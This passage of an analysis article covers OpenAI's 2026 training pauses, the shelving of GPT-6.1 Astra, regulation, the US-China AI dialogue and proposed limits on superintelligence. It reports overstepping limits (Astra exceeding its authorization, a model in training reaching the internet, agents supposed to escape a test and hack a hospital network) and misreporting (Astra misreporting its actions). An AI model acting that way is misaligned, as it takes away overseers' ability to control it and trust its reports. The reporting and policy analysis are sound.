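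Jain described a trade-off behind the problem. Rewarding a model for persisting with difficult tasks makes it give up less often, but may also make it more willing to work around restrictions. OpenAI held the model back on the eve of its annual developer conference and gave no new release date, though it could have sold a more persistent model and accepted some of that risk.

| Decision | How long it lasted | Reason OpenAI gave | Did OpenAI mention China or a US lead? |
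|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 companies | 26 June to 9 July | Government request; uncertainty about misuse | No |
| RL paused on models intended for release | Two weeks after the July incident | Stronger security and monitoring | No |
| Largest RL run held back | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment; safer training environment | No |
| Training, evaluation and tool use paused for the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model in training had reached the internet | Not in its reported statements |
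| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | No new date | Exceeding its authorization and misreporting its actions | Not in Jain's reported remarks |

### Was OpenAI spending a lead?

The two general training pauses lasted 25 days in total. If Chinese models were about eight months behind, as CAISI estimated in April, that was roughly a tenth of the gap. A company worried only about China could have paused for that long without much risk of losing first place.

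OpenAI seems to have worried more about its American competitors. In August it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November it said the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

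Anthropic has been more explicit than OpenAI about how competition affects a decision to pause. It had promised to stop training if a model's capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI has never said that caution depends on having a lead, and it paused without claiming to have one.

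This evidence doesn't show why OpenAI paused. It may have been concerned about safety, but it also had reason to avoid another public hacking incident. The government had recently restricted GPT-5.6 and forced two Anthropic models off the market, so OpenAI may have preferred to slow down voluntarily rather than wait for an order. Whatever its motives, OpenAI did delay, and some of the delays were expensive.

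A long pause that was not prompted by an incident, made while a competitor moved ahead, would be better evidence that OpenAI put safety first. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because the reported reasons were test results. But customers also have little use for a model that misreports its own work, so OpenAI could have made the same decision for commercial reasons.

### Proposals to pace development

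An employee letter in July was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first on its own.

According to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, Altman publicly agreed with Amodei about the need to "pace the frontier" and said that outside evaluators should be able to examine AI systems. He also pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, a step a company can take alone. Evaluators can discover that a model is dangerous and warn people, but only the company or a legal order can slow a training run.

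The second step matters most for the argument about a US lead, because American companies can use a lead over China to work on safety only if they slow down together. Altman has not made this argument for an industry agreement, though it would connect his case for staying ahead with his agreement to slow down.

The companies have so far slowed down separately. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. That was longer than either of OpenAI's general training pauses. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Greek outlet InfoCom.

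### From voluntary tests to mandatory rules

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national AI safety rules, Reuters reported. In March 2025, it had offered voluntary federal testing in return for relief from state laws. In November 2025, it still wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on most developers and almost all uses of current AI, and it opposed a "50-state patchwork".

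The change had begun in June, when OpenAI asked Congress to require federal tests of the most capable models. In August it asked for a stronger version of SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law. According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the additions would require companies to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and protect the models from hackers throughout development.

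In 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. It could argue that it has been consistent, since the new rules would cover only the most capable systems and it said in 2025 that superintelligence would need different treatment. But by its own account, models were already approaching AGI when it made that request. The July incident, which showed that a model can do serious harm before release, probably did more to change its position.

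A legal requirement would also benefit OpenAI commercially, because its new monitoring takes a lot of compute and competitors would have to pay for something similar. This motive is self-interested, but it is also a good reason for a safety rule, since otherwise the most careful company bears a cost that the others avoid.

### Using China against new rules

President Trump has used the rivalry with China to resist the kind of regulation OpenAI now requests, arguing that new rules would handicap American companies. In late September, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that people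 had to watch.

His reasoning follows easily from the two futures in Altman's 2024 op-ed. OpenAI has added reasons for caution since then, but an official can't use its original argument to tell a useful safety rule from a harmful delay.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

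OpenAI signed the accord 20 days after asking for mandatory rules. The auditors may find real problems, but the accord leaves the company to decide what to do about them. A company can sign a weak agreement and still support a stronger law, but a government that has obtained signatures may feel less pressure to write one.

### Talks with Beijing

Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI on 23 September, according to the Associated Press. The council's permanent members include China and Russia, two of the governments Altman had warned about in 2024. OpenAI says its second pause had begun three days before the briefing, but the company didn't disclose it until 25 September.

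That week Trump and Xi agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The dialogue's name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Beijing called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

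Before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would try to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. He also said neither side should have illusions about their differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

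The incident channel has an obvious use after the events of 2026. If agents escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese hospital network, Chinese investigators would trace the attack to an American company that works with the US military, and they might reasonably suspect that Washington had ordered it. A quick and credible warning from American officials could keep China from retaliating. A Chinese warning could do the same if the agents came from China, and both countries would benefit without either slowing its AI development.

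Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this, so it rests on Bessent's account and has no published definition. A person who approves every AI recommendation within seconds takes part in the decision without controlling it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army hopes to gain an advantage by using AI to make decisions faster. He feared that without clear limits, commanders under pressure would come to rely on its recommendations.

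In 2024 Altman wrote that there was no third option. The dialogue between the United States and China is not yet one, since none of its four aims would limit how capable a system either country may build. But joint limits would need shared testing methods and a trusted way to report failures, and the two governments are now discussing both while they compete over chips. Altman also wanted the United States to keep talking to China, and the talks fit that part of his op-ed, but they weaken his claim that everyone has to choose between two futures.

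### A limit on superintelligence

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. They thought even a perfectly aligned system might slip out of human control if people could no longer understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had expressed a similar worry eight days earlier.

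Altman and Brockman also wanted developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. At the first threshold, a developer whose model fell below an agreed perplexity would have to show that people could still monitor it.

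OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores on this measure are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step, InfoCom reported, citing TechCrunch. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity while one solved much harder problems. OpenAI suggested using other evaluations as well. It also published its own perplexity scores over time, but calculated them with internal code that outsiders cannot check.

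Amodei had proposed legislation a few hours earlier that would require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced systems, according to Republic World. Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce their limits and what governments would do. That gap matters more because they described countries as having a growing stake in building the most capable systems. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. An American company can keep that promise on its own, but doing so would not stop a Chinese company or government from going ahead.
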